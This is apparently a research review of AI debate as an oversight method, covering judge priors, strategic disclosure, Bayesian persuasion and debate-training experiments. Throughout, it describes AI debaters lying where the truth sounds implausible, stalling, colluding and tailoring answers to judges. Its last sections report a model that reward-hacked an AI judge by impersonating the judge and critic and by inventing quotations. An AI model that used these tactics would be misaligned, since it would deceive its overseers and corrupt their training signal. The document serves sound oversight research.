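An AI system that proposes its own questions could do this. Di Tillio and colleagues show that letting exam candidates choose which questions to answer can make a test more or less informative, depending on how performance varies.

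The questions experimenters choose can also make plausibility misleading. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements about little-known scientific developments, one true and one false, and gave each debater a statement to defend. The debaters weren't told what the judges believed, so they couldn't have chosen anything to suit them. Yet before the debate, people picked the true statement only 41.3% of the time, partly because the researchers wanted about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. A judge who had learned elsewhere to be 80% confident in first impressions would have been badly overconfident on these questions.

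In an open debate, the system can also decide when to lie. Suppose it is asked all of the same 1,000 questions, and it tells the truth on the 800 where the truth sounds plausible and lies on the other 200. A judge who always believes the plausible answer is right 80% of the time but wrong every time the system lies. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem, because it matches what the calibrated prior predicts.

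There is some evidence that models choose sides to suit the judge. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which the models' views stayed the same after rewording. They then asked each model which side it wanted to defend, and described the judge as someone likely to hold the opposite view. All four models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge.

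These questions had no correct answers, so the switches weren't lies about facts. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, so switching seems to have put them at a disadvantage. But the judge in those debates was another AI model instructed to be objective. A judge who really held the opposite view might have rewarded the switch.

### Average-case and worst-case reliability

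The judge in the 1,000-question example is reliable on average but fails on every question where the system lies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* defines worst-case and average-case standards for debates in a formal model. A debate meets the worst-case standard if the error under optimal play is small in every possible world, and the average-case standard if that error is small on average, with each world weighted by its prior probability.

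One of the paper's examples asks whether every feature on a list is present. For illustration, suppose the list has ten features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and each debater reveals five. "Yes" is true in only one world out of 1,024, so a judge who always says "no" is almost never wrong.

In that one world, however, the honest debater has to defend "yes". It reveals five features, all present, while its opponent uses its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge calculates a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, that the other five are all present, so it gets the answer wrong even though it applies Bayes' rule to everything it was shown. The paper proves that the error in the worst world can reach its maximum if an answer depends on even one more feature than each debater can reveal.

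Average-case reliability is a reasonable standard if nobody is steering the judge towards the cases it gets wrong. If someone chooses the questions or when to lie, the judge will meet those cases far more often than the prior implies, and worst-case reliability matters more. For example, an error rate of one in 1,024 offers little protection if the system lies only in the cases the judge gets wrong.

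### What a sceptical judge can learn from silence

The judge in the ten-feature example overlooked that the debater defending "no" never pointed to a missing feature, though doing so would have won the debate at once. The formal model assumes a judge who ignores that debaters select their evidence. A judge who took this selection into account, and was sure this debater knew all ten features, could conclude that none was missing and answer "yes".

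Economists have long studied this kind of inference. In one of Milgrom's examples, a salesman knows several facts about a product and can hide any of them but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad news, so a salesman with good facts shows them. A salesman with mediocre facts then has to show his too, since only worse ones remain hidden, and so on until everything relevant is out. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

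When the buyer has time for only k facts, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This is the same kind of correction as for the best of n falsehoods, but it requires the buyer to know how many facts there are, and a judge seldom knows how many falsehoods a debater passed over.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows enough about the subject and about what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary. Competition alone generally isn't enough for a decision-maker who lacks that sophistication or knowledge, but it can reduce or even remove the need for them if the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough.

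This is encouraging for debate, because a naive judge might not need to work out what a debater is hiding if the opponent reveals it. But the opponent needs enough turns to do so. In the ten-feature example, the honest debater wanted to show all ten features but had only five turns.

Silence is also weaker evidence when a debater may not know the damaging fact. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), a sender who reports nothing may be hiding something or may have learned nothing. The more likely it is that the sender was informed, the more its silence should lower the reader's belief in the sender's case. Suppose the debater defending "no" would find and point out a missing feature 90% of the time. Its silence is then 10 times as likely if nothing is missing as if something is, and the judge's belief in "yes" should rise from 3% to about 24%. If the debater would find and point out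 a missing feature 99% of the time, the judge's belief should rise to about 76%. Judges can therefore treat a strong debater's silence as stronger evidence than a weak debater's, if the debater had the chance to speak.

These results also depend on limits to what the parties can misstate. Milgrom's salesman can't lie, and Milgrom and Roberts consider information that the decision-maker can verify. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) allows limited misreporting and finds that a maximally sceptical receiver still learns everything the sender discovered. A debater can invent a missing feature, but this helps the debater only if the judge can't check it. When parties may be dishonest, a judge could instead consider how hard the evidence was to produce. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models legal penalties that depend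 on evidence that is harder or easier to produce depending on how the person actually behaved.

An honest debater may want to warn the judge that its opponent picked an answer because it sounds good. But the dishonest debater can just as easily say this about the true answer, so unless the judge can check the warning, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A checkable fact that the false answer can't explain is much stronger evidence, because the dishonest debater will rarely find one that counts as heavily against the true answer.

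## How can a debater use the prior to win with a false answer?

A debater can win with a false answer even if every statement they make in support of it is true. If the debate ends before the judge has heard everything relevant, the judge has to rely on the prior for the rest. A dishonest debater whose answer fits the prior only needs to keep the missing information from coming out. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, shows how this can happen in a simple game called feature debate.

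### A debate made only of true facts

In feature debate, a world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of the features. For a yes/no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Both debaters know every feature. They choose their answers, then take turns revealing one feature at a time, in a random speaking order. After N rounds, the judge has seen 2N features. The judge starts with a prior over the possible worlds, updates it by Bayes' rule, and calculates the expected answer, which for a yes/no question is the probability of yes. The debater whose answer is closer to that number wins.

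Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about the features. The judge can check one feature per debate, so an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could punish it.

They call a debate truth-promoting if it meets the worst-case standard with no error. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, an N-round debate is truth-promoting, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more feature, the error in the worst world can reach its maximum of 1. For some such questions, even the average error over all worlds is 1/2, no better than answering "50%" to every yes/no question.

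This judge ignores the debaters' selection of evidence, as Kovařík and Carey acknowledge in a footnote, but otherwise reasons perfectly.

### Unfair questions

The ten-feature list in the previous section is an unfair question, meaning that one answer takes more arguments to prove than the other. To see how the judge's belief changes during such a debate, suppose a building is in danger only if all five of its fire safeguards are broken, and each is as likely to be broken as working. The correct prior for danger is 1/32. If all five are broken, the honest debater has to show them one at a time, while the opponent again mentions only irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the walls.

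| Broken safeguards shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief that the building is in danger | 3% | 6% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

A three-round debate ends with the judge putting the probability of danger at 25%. "No danger" is closer to 25% than "danger" is, so the false answer wins even though the honest debater has shown three broken safeguards and the opponent has shown nothing relevant. If the debaters could answer with any number, 25% would be the best answer for both. Training on such debates would teach the honest debater to say 25% about a building it knows is in danger.

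The judge's prior is correct, and the judge is right about 31 of every 32 buildings. The judge is wrong only about the buildings in danger, which are presumably the reason for asking. If even one safeguard works, the debater defending "no danger" can settle the matter by pointing to it. As in the ten-feature example, a judge who noticed that this debater never named a working safeguard could do better.

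A partial proof helps less the more surprising the truth is. If such safeguards were broken only 1% of the time, the judge would still be 99% sure that the building was safe after seeing four broken ones. Kovařík and Carey get an error of 1 by taking this to the limit, where each necessary feature must take one exact value out of infinitely many. The judge's belief in the truth then stays at 0 until the last feature appears.

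Short debates are more accurate when no single feature can decide the answer. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, the third by at most 1/8, and so on. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/16 after sixteen, even if each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. The fire safeguards are a much harder case because the state of any one of them can change the answer from yes to no.

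### Unstable debates

In other debates, the verdict stays uncertain until the judge knows every relevant fact. Suppose a yes/no message passes through five relays, each equally likely to reverse it or pass it on unchanged, and the debate is about whether the message arrives reversed. It does if an odd number of relays reverse it. The last relay could always flip the answer, so the judge stays at 50% until all five are known. In a four-round debate, a debater who says nothing about the relays can keep the judge at 50%. This happens whichever relays reverse the message, so unlike the judge of the fire safeguards, this judge isn't even right on average.

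A skewed prior makes the judge confident instead of undecided. Suppose relays reverse a message only 1% of the time, but in this case all five did. The judge's belief that the message arrives reversed, which is true, changes like this:

| Reversing relays shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief in the truth | 5% | 96% | 3% | 98% | 1% | 100% |

After each statement, the judge assumes that no more surprises are coming, so it is nearly certain of whichever answer the latest statement supports. In a two-round debate, whoever speaks last can choose the verdict by revealing one more relay or by mentioning something irrelevant. The same pattern appears in the original proposal's holiday debate, where each remark about the passport reversed the judge's view.

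Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of speaking changes the result substantially, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. In feature debate, the largest possible error is at least half the gap between the final beliefs that the two orders produce. The test can't show that a debate is sound, though, since the fire safeguard debate ends at 25% in either order and is still wrong.

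In 2025 experiments on questions of opinion, Carro and colleagues found that debates in which AI models spoke in turn significantly favoured the second speaker. Those questions had no correct answers, so the experiments could not measure how often the order of speaking led to a wrong verdict. Kovařík and Carey say that the first speaker may have the advantage in some real debates, by setting the terms in which the judge thinks about the question.

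### Distracting evidence

A dishonest debater can also raise a problem that sounds serious but takes time to answer. In the model, a problem is a feature value so unlikely that the judge had disregarded it, and each problem has an equally unlikely fix. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the truth falls to 0. The honest debater can restore that belief by revealing the fix, but doing so uses up a turn.

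For example, suppose the honest debater cites an inspection report to show that a sprinkler is broken. The opponent replies, truthfully, that the inspector was suspended that year. The honest debater then has to explain that the suspension began after the inspection, and the judge ends up knowing no more about the sprinkler than before the objection.

Suppose the honest debater needs five turns to prove the true answer and has eight. Four objections that each take one turn to answer would bring the total to nine, so the proof would fail. If each objection took two turns to answer, two would be enough. Kovařík and Carey also consider problems where the honest debater may need any number of rounds to answer a single argument from the opponent.

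Eventually the judge "runs out of patience" and goes with a first impression that may be wrong. Every wasted turn therefore helps a debater defending a plausible falsehood against an opponent who needs time to finish proving a counterintuitive truth. A dishonest debater has reason to choose a plausible falsehood because it sounds better at the start and wins if nothing is settled by the end.

The judge could ask the debaters to argue about whether one of them is stalling, but Kovařík and Carey warn that this second debate may be harder to judge than the first. Another option is to let the honest debater narrow the argument to one disputed step, as in the example of counting prime numbers, so that a single refutation is enough.

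### A judge who starts from the wrong prior

The judges above all had correct priors. To model a biased judge, Kovařík and Carey suggest changing only the prior, so that it differs from the true distribution of worlds. The judge still updates correctly on every fact. They don't analyse this case in detail, but suggest that failures an unbiased judge meets only in the worst worlds might become normal for a biased one.

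In the fire safeguards example, suppose each safeguard is actually broken 90% of the time, so 59% of the buildings are in danger. The judge believes each safeguard has only a 50% chance of being broken. The debate lasts three rounds.

| | Judge with the correct prior | Judge with the wrong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in danger before the debate | 59% | 3% |
| Belief in danger after seeing three broken safeguards | 81% | 25% |
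| Verdict when all five are broken (59% of buildings) | Right | Wrong |
| Verdict when at least one works (41% of buildings) | Right | Right |

The judge with the correct prior is right about every building, while the judge with the wrong prior is right about 41% of them. The wrong prior's error about each safeguard is large but not absurd, and it becomes extreme because the judge multiplies it five times.

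With five rounds, both judges would be right about every building, because they would have seen all five safeguards and wouldn't need to estimate the state of any of them. The wrong prior would then matter only if it gave the true world zero probability.

Any method that relies on human judgement fails if the judge is wrong enough, so debate isn't unique in failing when the judge's bias can be arbitrarily large. It is more useful to know how much bias a debate of a given length can overcome.

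### How many rounds it takes to overcome a prior

Kovařík and Carey give a formula for debates whose arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as the pros and cons of buying a car. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + the sum of the strengths of all the arguments

The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of its odds, so 0 means a 50% probability and a positive number means the answer is more likely than not. An argument's strength is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The strength is positive if the argument supports the answer and negative if it counts against it. The formula assumes that the arguments are independent once the answer is fixed, and that the judge knows how strong each one is.

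Each debater should then use their strongest arguments, in any order. The relay problem can't arise, because each argument favours the same answer whatever else the judge has heard.

Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 against the true answer. In each round, the honest debater makes an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 for their own side, and the dishonest debater makes one with a likelihood ratio of 2 for theirs. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the true answer by 1.5.

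| Rounds completed | Belief in the truth, starting at 9 to 1 against | Belief in the truth, starting at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 69% |
| 3 | 27% | 77% |
| 4 | 36% | 84% |
| 5 | 46% | 88% |
| 6 | 56% | 92% |

If the prior favors the false answer 9 to 1, the honest debater pulls ahead only in the sixth round, despite having the better argument in every round. From even odds, the honest debater would lead after one round. A dishonest debater who can choose an answer with that advantage can therefore win every debate of five rounds or fewer with the weaker arguments.

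The number of rounds the honest debater needs to pull ahead rises slowly as the prior against the truth grows, and quickly as the two sides' arguments get closer in strength. With a prior of 99 to 1 against the truth, the honest debater pulls ahead in round 12. With the original prior and dishonest arguments worth 2.5 instead of 2, this happens in round 13.

A judge can see this coming if the debaters lead with their strongest arguments. Suppose the debate in the table has three rounds, and the odds after the second are 1 to 4. The honest debater's next argument can't be stronger than the last one, so it can raise the odds to at most 3 to 4. Kovařík and Carey point out that a judge could stop there without changing the outcome. They also show how to bound the error if the judge knows how many arguments exist. If there are ten and the judge has heard six, the other four could each multiply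 or divide the odds by up to 3, or by up to 81 altogether. The judge's 27% after three rounds could then end up anywhere from less than 1% to about 97%, so the unheard arguments could still reverse the verdict.

The six-round result also assumes that the honest debater never runs short of good arguments. Suppose instead that the honest side's lead, measured in log-odds, halves after each round. Then all the rounds together multiply the odds by no more than 2.25, and the judge's confidence in the true answer never exceeds 20%. If the prior of 9 to 1 against the true answer was correct, 20% is the right conclusion, because the evidence was too weak to support more. If the correct prior was even odds, the judge should have ended near 69%. More rounds can't correct this error, because the wrong prior keeps the odds nine times too low.

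*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses a similar model, which adds up log-odds in the same way but limits how far each debater can move the judge. If each debater could shift the odds by at most a factor of 8, a judge who started at 9 to 1 against the truth would never change sides, even if the dishonest debater said nothing.

A fixed number of rounds can also keep the judge from seeing how much evidence each side has. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, the honest debater has twenty arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the dishonest debater has three, each with a ratio of 3. Together, the arguments favour the truth by almost 39,000 to 1. But after three rounds of one argument each, the judge's odds on the truth are 8 to 27, a probability of 23%. The honest debater takes the lead only in round five, after the opponent has run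 out of arguments.

A judge who could tell how many arguments each side had to choose from would not make this mistake. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagines a politician judging two economists who disagree about the minimum wage. Each submits historical examples, and an economist whose example doesn't support their own side loses immediately. The politician designs the contest to measure how freely each economist could choose examples, and uses this to estimate which of them had more available. The judge in feature debate doesn't estimate this.

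*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that extra turns can make up for a weak judge. Researchers trained a model using an AI judge's verdicts as its reward. The judge saw either the answer alone, the answer with a critique, or the answer with a critique and a rebuttal. Training with the rebuttal under a deliberately weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as training with only the critique under the normal judge. However, the weakened judge's verdicts started out less reliable and lost reliability during training at about the same rate as the normal judge's. The experiment also weakened the judge's ability rather than giving it a false belief, so it doesn't show how many extra turns it would take to overcome a wrong prior.

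### What one persuader can do

An adviser without an opponent can take advantage of a prior even if the judge is a perfect Bayesian who knows what the adviser wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result honestly.

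If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If it always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation implicates the defendant | 30 | 30 |
| Investigation clears the defendant | 0 | 40 |

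When the investigation implicates a defendant, he is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the judge's beliefs to average out to her prior. She thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60 cases and 0% likely in the other 40, which averages 30%. Her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefited from it.

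The prosecutor needs to know the prior to do this. If the judge believed only 25% of defendants were guilty, for example, the same investigation would raise her belief in a defendant's guilt to only 44% when it implicated him, and she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor would also gain less from a judge who demanded more certainty. If she convicted only at 90% or above, he could get at most about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about 3 of them of innocent people.

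This prosecutor is probably more constrained than an AI consultant would be, because he can't hide an unwelcome result and has to design the investigation before he knows what it will find. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the same framework to study a person who relies on a single misaligned AI system.

### What an opponent changes

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who wants acquittals and can also design an investigation. If neither side randomises, then in the only equilibrium the judge learns the truth in every case and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

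The result depends on each attorney being able to add information but not remove it. If the judge is unsure and about to convict, the defence gains by investigating further, because some defendants will then go free. If she is unsure and about to acquit, the prosecutor gains by investigating further. So one of them always has a reason to investigate further until she is certain.

Adversarial debate aims at this kind of outcome, and here it removes the whole of the prosecutor's advantage. Gentzkow and Kamenica say that their main results need four strong assumptions:

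- Investigations are free, and either side can carry out any investigation it likes.
- Each side can coordinate its results with the other's in any way, which would be impossible if each investigation had its own random errors.
- Neither side has private information that the judge could infer from its choice of investigation.
- The judge is a perfect Bayesian who can take in everything at no cost.

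Because of the last assumption, no sender can drown out the others with useless messages. The judge in feature debate has time for only 2N facts, so an irrelevant fact from one side takes up time the judge could have spent on a relevant one. A debater can therefore win there by stalling, which the prosecutor in the courtroom model can't do. The other assumptions are also doubtful for AI debate, because debaters may already know the answer and the honest one may not be able to find the refutation it needs.

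The two sides also need strongly opposed interests. In another version of the trial, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the court must decide whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. Both attorneys want to keep terrorist organisations from learning about the CIA's methods, and if they care about this enough, both prefer to reveal nothing. At one intermediate level of concern, an equilibrium can leave the judge at 25% in nine cases out of ten and at 75% in the tenth. Two AI debaters that shared an interest in hiding something could also leave the judge uncertain. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters could similarly agree not to expose each other if the rewards aren't strictly zero-sum.

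An opponent doesn't always help the judge, even when the debaters' interests are opposed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or decrease how much people reveal, depending on what information each side can provide.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a different reason to expect competition to help. It considers several AI advisers that each try to influence a user's decisions rather than win a judge's verdict. None of them has to share the user's goals, as long as some weighted average of their goals comes close to the user's. For example, a patient who cares equally about longevity and comfort might consult one adviser that cares only about longevity and another that cares only about comfort. In equilibrium, the patient can then do about as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser.

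An assigned debate doesn't meet this condition. Whatever the truth is, one debater wants the judge to choose answer A and the other wants the judge to choose B. No weighted average of those goals is equivalent to wanting the judge to choose the true answer. The honest debater therefore has to rely on being able to rebut its opponent in the time available.

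## Does the judge who is most often right also reward honesty best?

The judge who is most often right does not necessarily reward honesty best. In debate training, a verdict is both the judge's belief about which answer is true and a reward that shapes the debaters. A judge can be good at identifying the true answer and bad at rewarding the debaters, or the reverse.

In the earlier example, the plausible answer is true on 80 of the 100 questions, and the arguments point to the truth 75% of the time. The judge with the 4:1 prior always picks the plausible answer, while the judge who starts at even odds follows the arguments. Now suppose one debater chooses which answer to defend, its opponent defends the other, and training rewards each win.

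| | Judge who uses the prior | Judge who starts at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right, if the debater always tells the truth | 80% | 75% |
| Wins for a debater who always tells the truth | 80% | 75% |
| Wins for a debater who always gives the plausible answer | 100% | 65% |

The 65% comes from winning 60 of the 80 debates where the plausible answer is true and 5 of the 20 where it's false.

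The more accurate judge rewards the worse policy. People use the trained system without a debate, so the judges should be compared by the answers they teach it to give. The judge who uses the prior teaches it to give the plausible answer, which is right 80% of the time, a rate the judge could have matched alone. The judge who starts at even odds teaches it to tell the truth on all 100 questions.

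With the judge who uses the prior, a debater's win rate is the share of its answers that are plausible. With the judge who starts at even odds, the win rate is 25% plus half the share of the debater's answers that are true, so each additional true answer raises it.

Suppose a judge picks the true answer to a question with probability p. A debater wins with probability p by defending the truth and 1 − p by defending the falsehood, so honesty is the better strategy on that question only if p is above 50%. For the judge with the prior, p is 100% on 80 questions and 0% on the other 20. The judge's accuracy is the average of p over all the questions, but a debater that can tell the questions apart can choose whether to be honest on each one.

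Some experimenters base debaters' rewards on the judge's stated confidence instead of on a win or a loss. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. This narrows the gap in the illustration but doesn't close it. If the reward is the probability the judge assigns to the debater's answer, the judge with the 4:1 prior gives the truthful debater an average reward of 74% and the plausible one 80%. The judge who starts at even odds gives them 62.5% and 57.5%.

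A judge can use one probability to reward the debaters and another to decide what to believe. The first would start from even odds and reflect only the arguments, and the second would also include the prior.

### What the illustration assumes

The conflict depends on how strong the arguments are. If they point to the truth 90% of the time, they outweigh the 4:1 prior and both judges follow them. A debater who always argues for the truth then wins 90% of debates, and one who always argues for the more plausible answer wins 74%.

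If the arguments vary in strength, some of the conflict remains. In the earlier example, the arguments were right 60% of the time on half the questions and 90% on the other half, and the judge with the prior followed only the strong ones. Against that judge, a debater who always tells the truth wins 85% of debates, and one who always gives the plausible answer wins 87%. A debater using the best policy wins 95% by telling the truth on 90 questions and lying on the 10 where the truth is counterintuitive and the arguments are weak. Better arguments reduce the number of questions where lying helps a debater win, but the debater can still gain by lying on those that remain.

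The judge who starts at even odds relies entirely on the arguments, which is a weakness if debaters learn to mislead. Suppose training made debaters so misleading that the arguments pointed to the truth only 40% of the time. This judge would then reward lying over honesty on every question. A judge who ignored the arguments and always picked the plausible answer would reward the truth on 80 of them.

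The illustration also assumes that the debater knows the truth. If it only has a guess that is right less than 80% of the time, it does better under either judge by giving the plausible answer. That isn't dishonest, because the plausible answer is then more likely to be right.

Finally, the judge with the prior can teach a debater to switch to the plausible answer only if the debater is free to choose its answer, which it isn't in an assigned debate. But this judge also gives debaters no reason to argue better, because its verdict never depends on what they say.

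### A judge who learns to trust the first speaker

A judge can also have a prior about the debaters instead of their answers. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, considers a judge who rules for the side that seems more likely to be right. He assumes a debate in which the first speaker picks an answer and the second has to pick a different one. If training has worked, the first speaker tells the truth and the second has to lie. A judge who knows this will believe the first speaker and dismiss the second speaker's objections as probable lies. The first speaker then wins whatever it says, so it has no incentive to stay honest.

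Suppose the first speaker has told the truth in 99 of every 100 debates. It now lies, and the opponent produces a refutation that is 20 times as likely to appear when the first speaker is lying. The judge's odds that the first speaker is telling the truth fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, so the judge is still 83% sure it is and rules for it. That confidence is well calibrated, but the lie is still rewarded, so perfect honesty isn't stable under this judge. If the judge keeps the prior up to date, lying stops being rewarded only once the first speaker lies in about one debate in 21, because a refutation is then enough to change the verdict.

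A judge who trusts neither debater has a different problem, which Demski illustrates with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters disagree about the sum of a long list, and they are supposed to keep splitting the list in half and claiming a sum for each part, as in the example of counting primes. A distrustful judge can check a few sums at the bottom of the transcript, but the other claims are unverified, so the judge can't work out the total. Debaters therefore gain little by splitting the list and may never learn to do it in training. Demski says a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he would want to see the argument for it.

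He also tries two stricter rules. The first rule counts a statement as true until someone refutes it, which gives the last speaker an unfair advantage. Under the second, the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. The first speaker can then refuse to give any reasons, since each reason would give the opponent something to attack, and win because the judge trusts first speakers.

Those who reply to Demski mostly look for ways to remove the judge's reason for trusting one speaker. Rohin Shah suggests making the game symmetric, so that both debaters have the same role. If both give the same answer, the experimenters can sample new ones. Demski worries that the two will often agree long before their answers are any good, because they are copies of one network. Shah replies that the experimenters could reward debaters for varied answers early in training and phase out the reward later.

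Vanessa Kosoy would use yes/no questions with assigned sides, so that the judge can't know in advance which side is right. Demski agrees that this greatly reduces his concern, but he points out that a truth-telling equilibrium no longer makes sense when the debaters don't choose what to defend. Kosoy adds that even a symmetric debate can go wrong if the debaters choose their own answers. As those answers improve, the judge may get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments.

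Paul Christiano, who helped to propose AI debate, thinks the judge's inference depends on how much time is left in the debate. If none is left, the judge makes a best guess. If time is left and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its speaker could have defended it in that time. A debater who doubts a statement can challenge it, which limits the rest of the debate to that statement. Christiano expects judges of short debates to fall back on their priors, held with low confidence, so a debater should do better with "I suspect X" than with "definitely X". He says that what to infer when two rival answers both survive in this way is "basically the open research question".

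Christiano also wrote that the instructions at the time simply told judges to assume that both answers were reasonable. The debater whose arguments were simple enough to support conclusively in the available time then usually won. That instruction is close to telling judges to start at even odds and decide on the arguments.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes changing the payoffs, with a scoring rule under which a debater does better by conceding honestly than by continuing a dishonest argument. In a zero-sum game, a debater caught defending a falsehood should keep defending it even with a slim chance of winning. Under the proposed rule, scores add up over the debate, so one dishonest statement gives a debater no reason to make another. Honesty still might not be the only equilibrium, because every argument may have a misleading rebuttal that convinces the judge at first.

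### What happens when a model trains against an AI judge

Two early training experiments assigned debaters their sides, so they had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* found no significant gain in judge accuracy, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to find one. Neither experiment could show whether training makes a system choose better answers, since the debaters didn't choose any.

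In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the August 2026 Google DeepMind study that tested a weakened judge, researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy, Alice, writes her own solution to a problem, and another copy, Bob, argues that it is wrong. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training and can solve about 67% of the problems itself. It gives eight verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

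They wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task. Accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a judge who accepts everything looks accurate whenever most solutions are right. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts track the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

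TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

The two judges in the illustration show why this measure is useful. Suppose the debater always gives the plausible answer. The judge who uses the prior accepts all 100 answers, which gives 80% accuracy and an MCC of 0. The judge who starts at even odds accepts 60 of the 80 true answers and 5 of the 20 false ones, which gives 75% accuracy and an MCC of 0.42.

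When Alice trained alone against the judge, her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. With Bob as a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks themselves were close:

| Training method | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
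| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The researchers consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because on tasks with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training. The comparison pools only three runs without a critic and four with one, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference.

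Without a critic, Alice learned tricks that had little to do with mathematics. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. She also used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These tricks carry over from one problem to the next more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the model trained on correct answers overfitted much more than the one trained on the judge's verdicts. Their explanation is that a judge's errors may be similar across all questions, while the skills needed to solve a problem are more specific to it. A judge's preference for plausible answers would be easy to learn for the same reason.

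Honest answers did seem to be rewarded on these problems. Even when the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong final answers, training brought her to about the same peak accuracy as before. They suspect it was easier to win by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem, though they call the test relatively mild.

In a separate experiment, Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when the team instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial assessment. In the second case, it would resemble the judge in the illustration whose prior outweighs the arguments.

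The weakened judge, which had to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first, was much easier to mislead. Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttal partly made up for this judge's weakness but added nothing with the normal judge. It also relied on capital letters and accusations.

The judge may also need a minimum level of ability. In tests without training, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a capability threshold. The DeepMind paper adds that in their work the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the critic knows no more than the judge, its arguments can't be worth more than the judge's own opinion.

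### Why the critic needed a word limit

The DeepMind results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. Without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards longer text. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers conclude that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default, unless something restricts the players. In the blog post, they also suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

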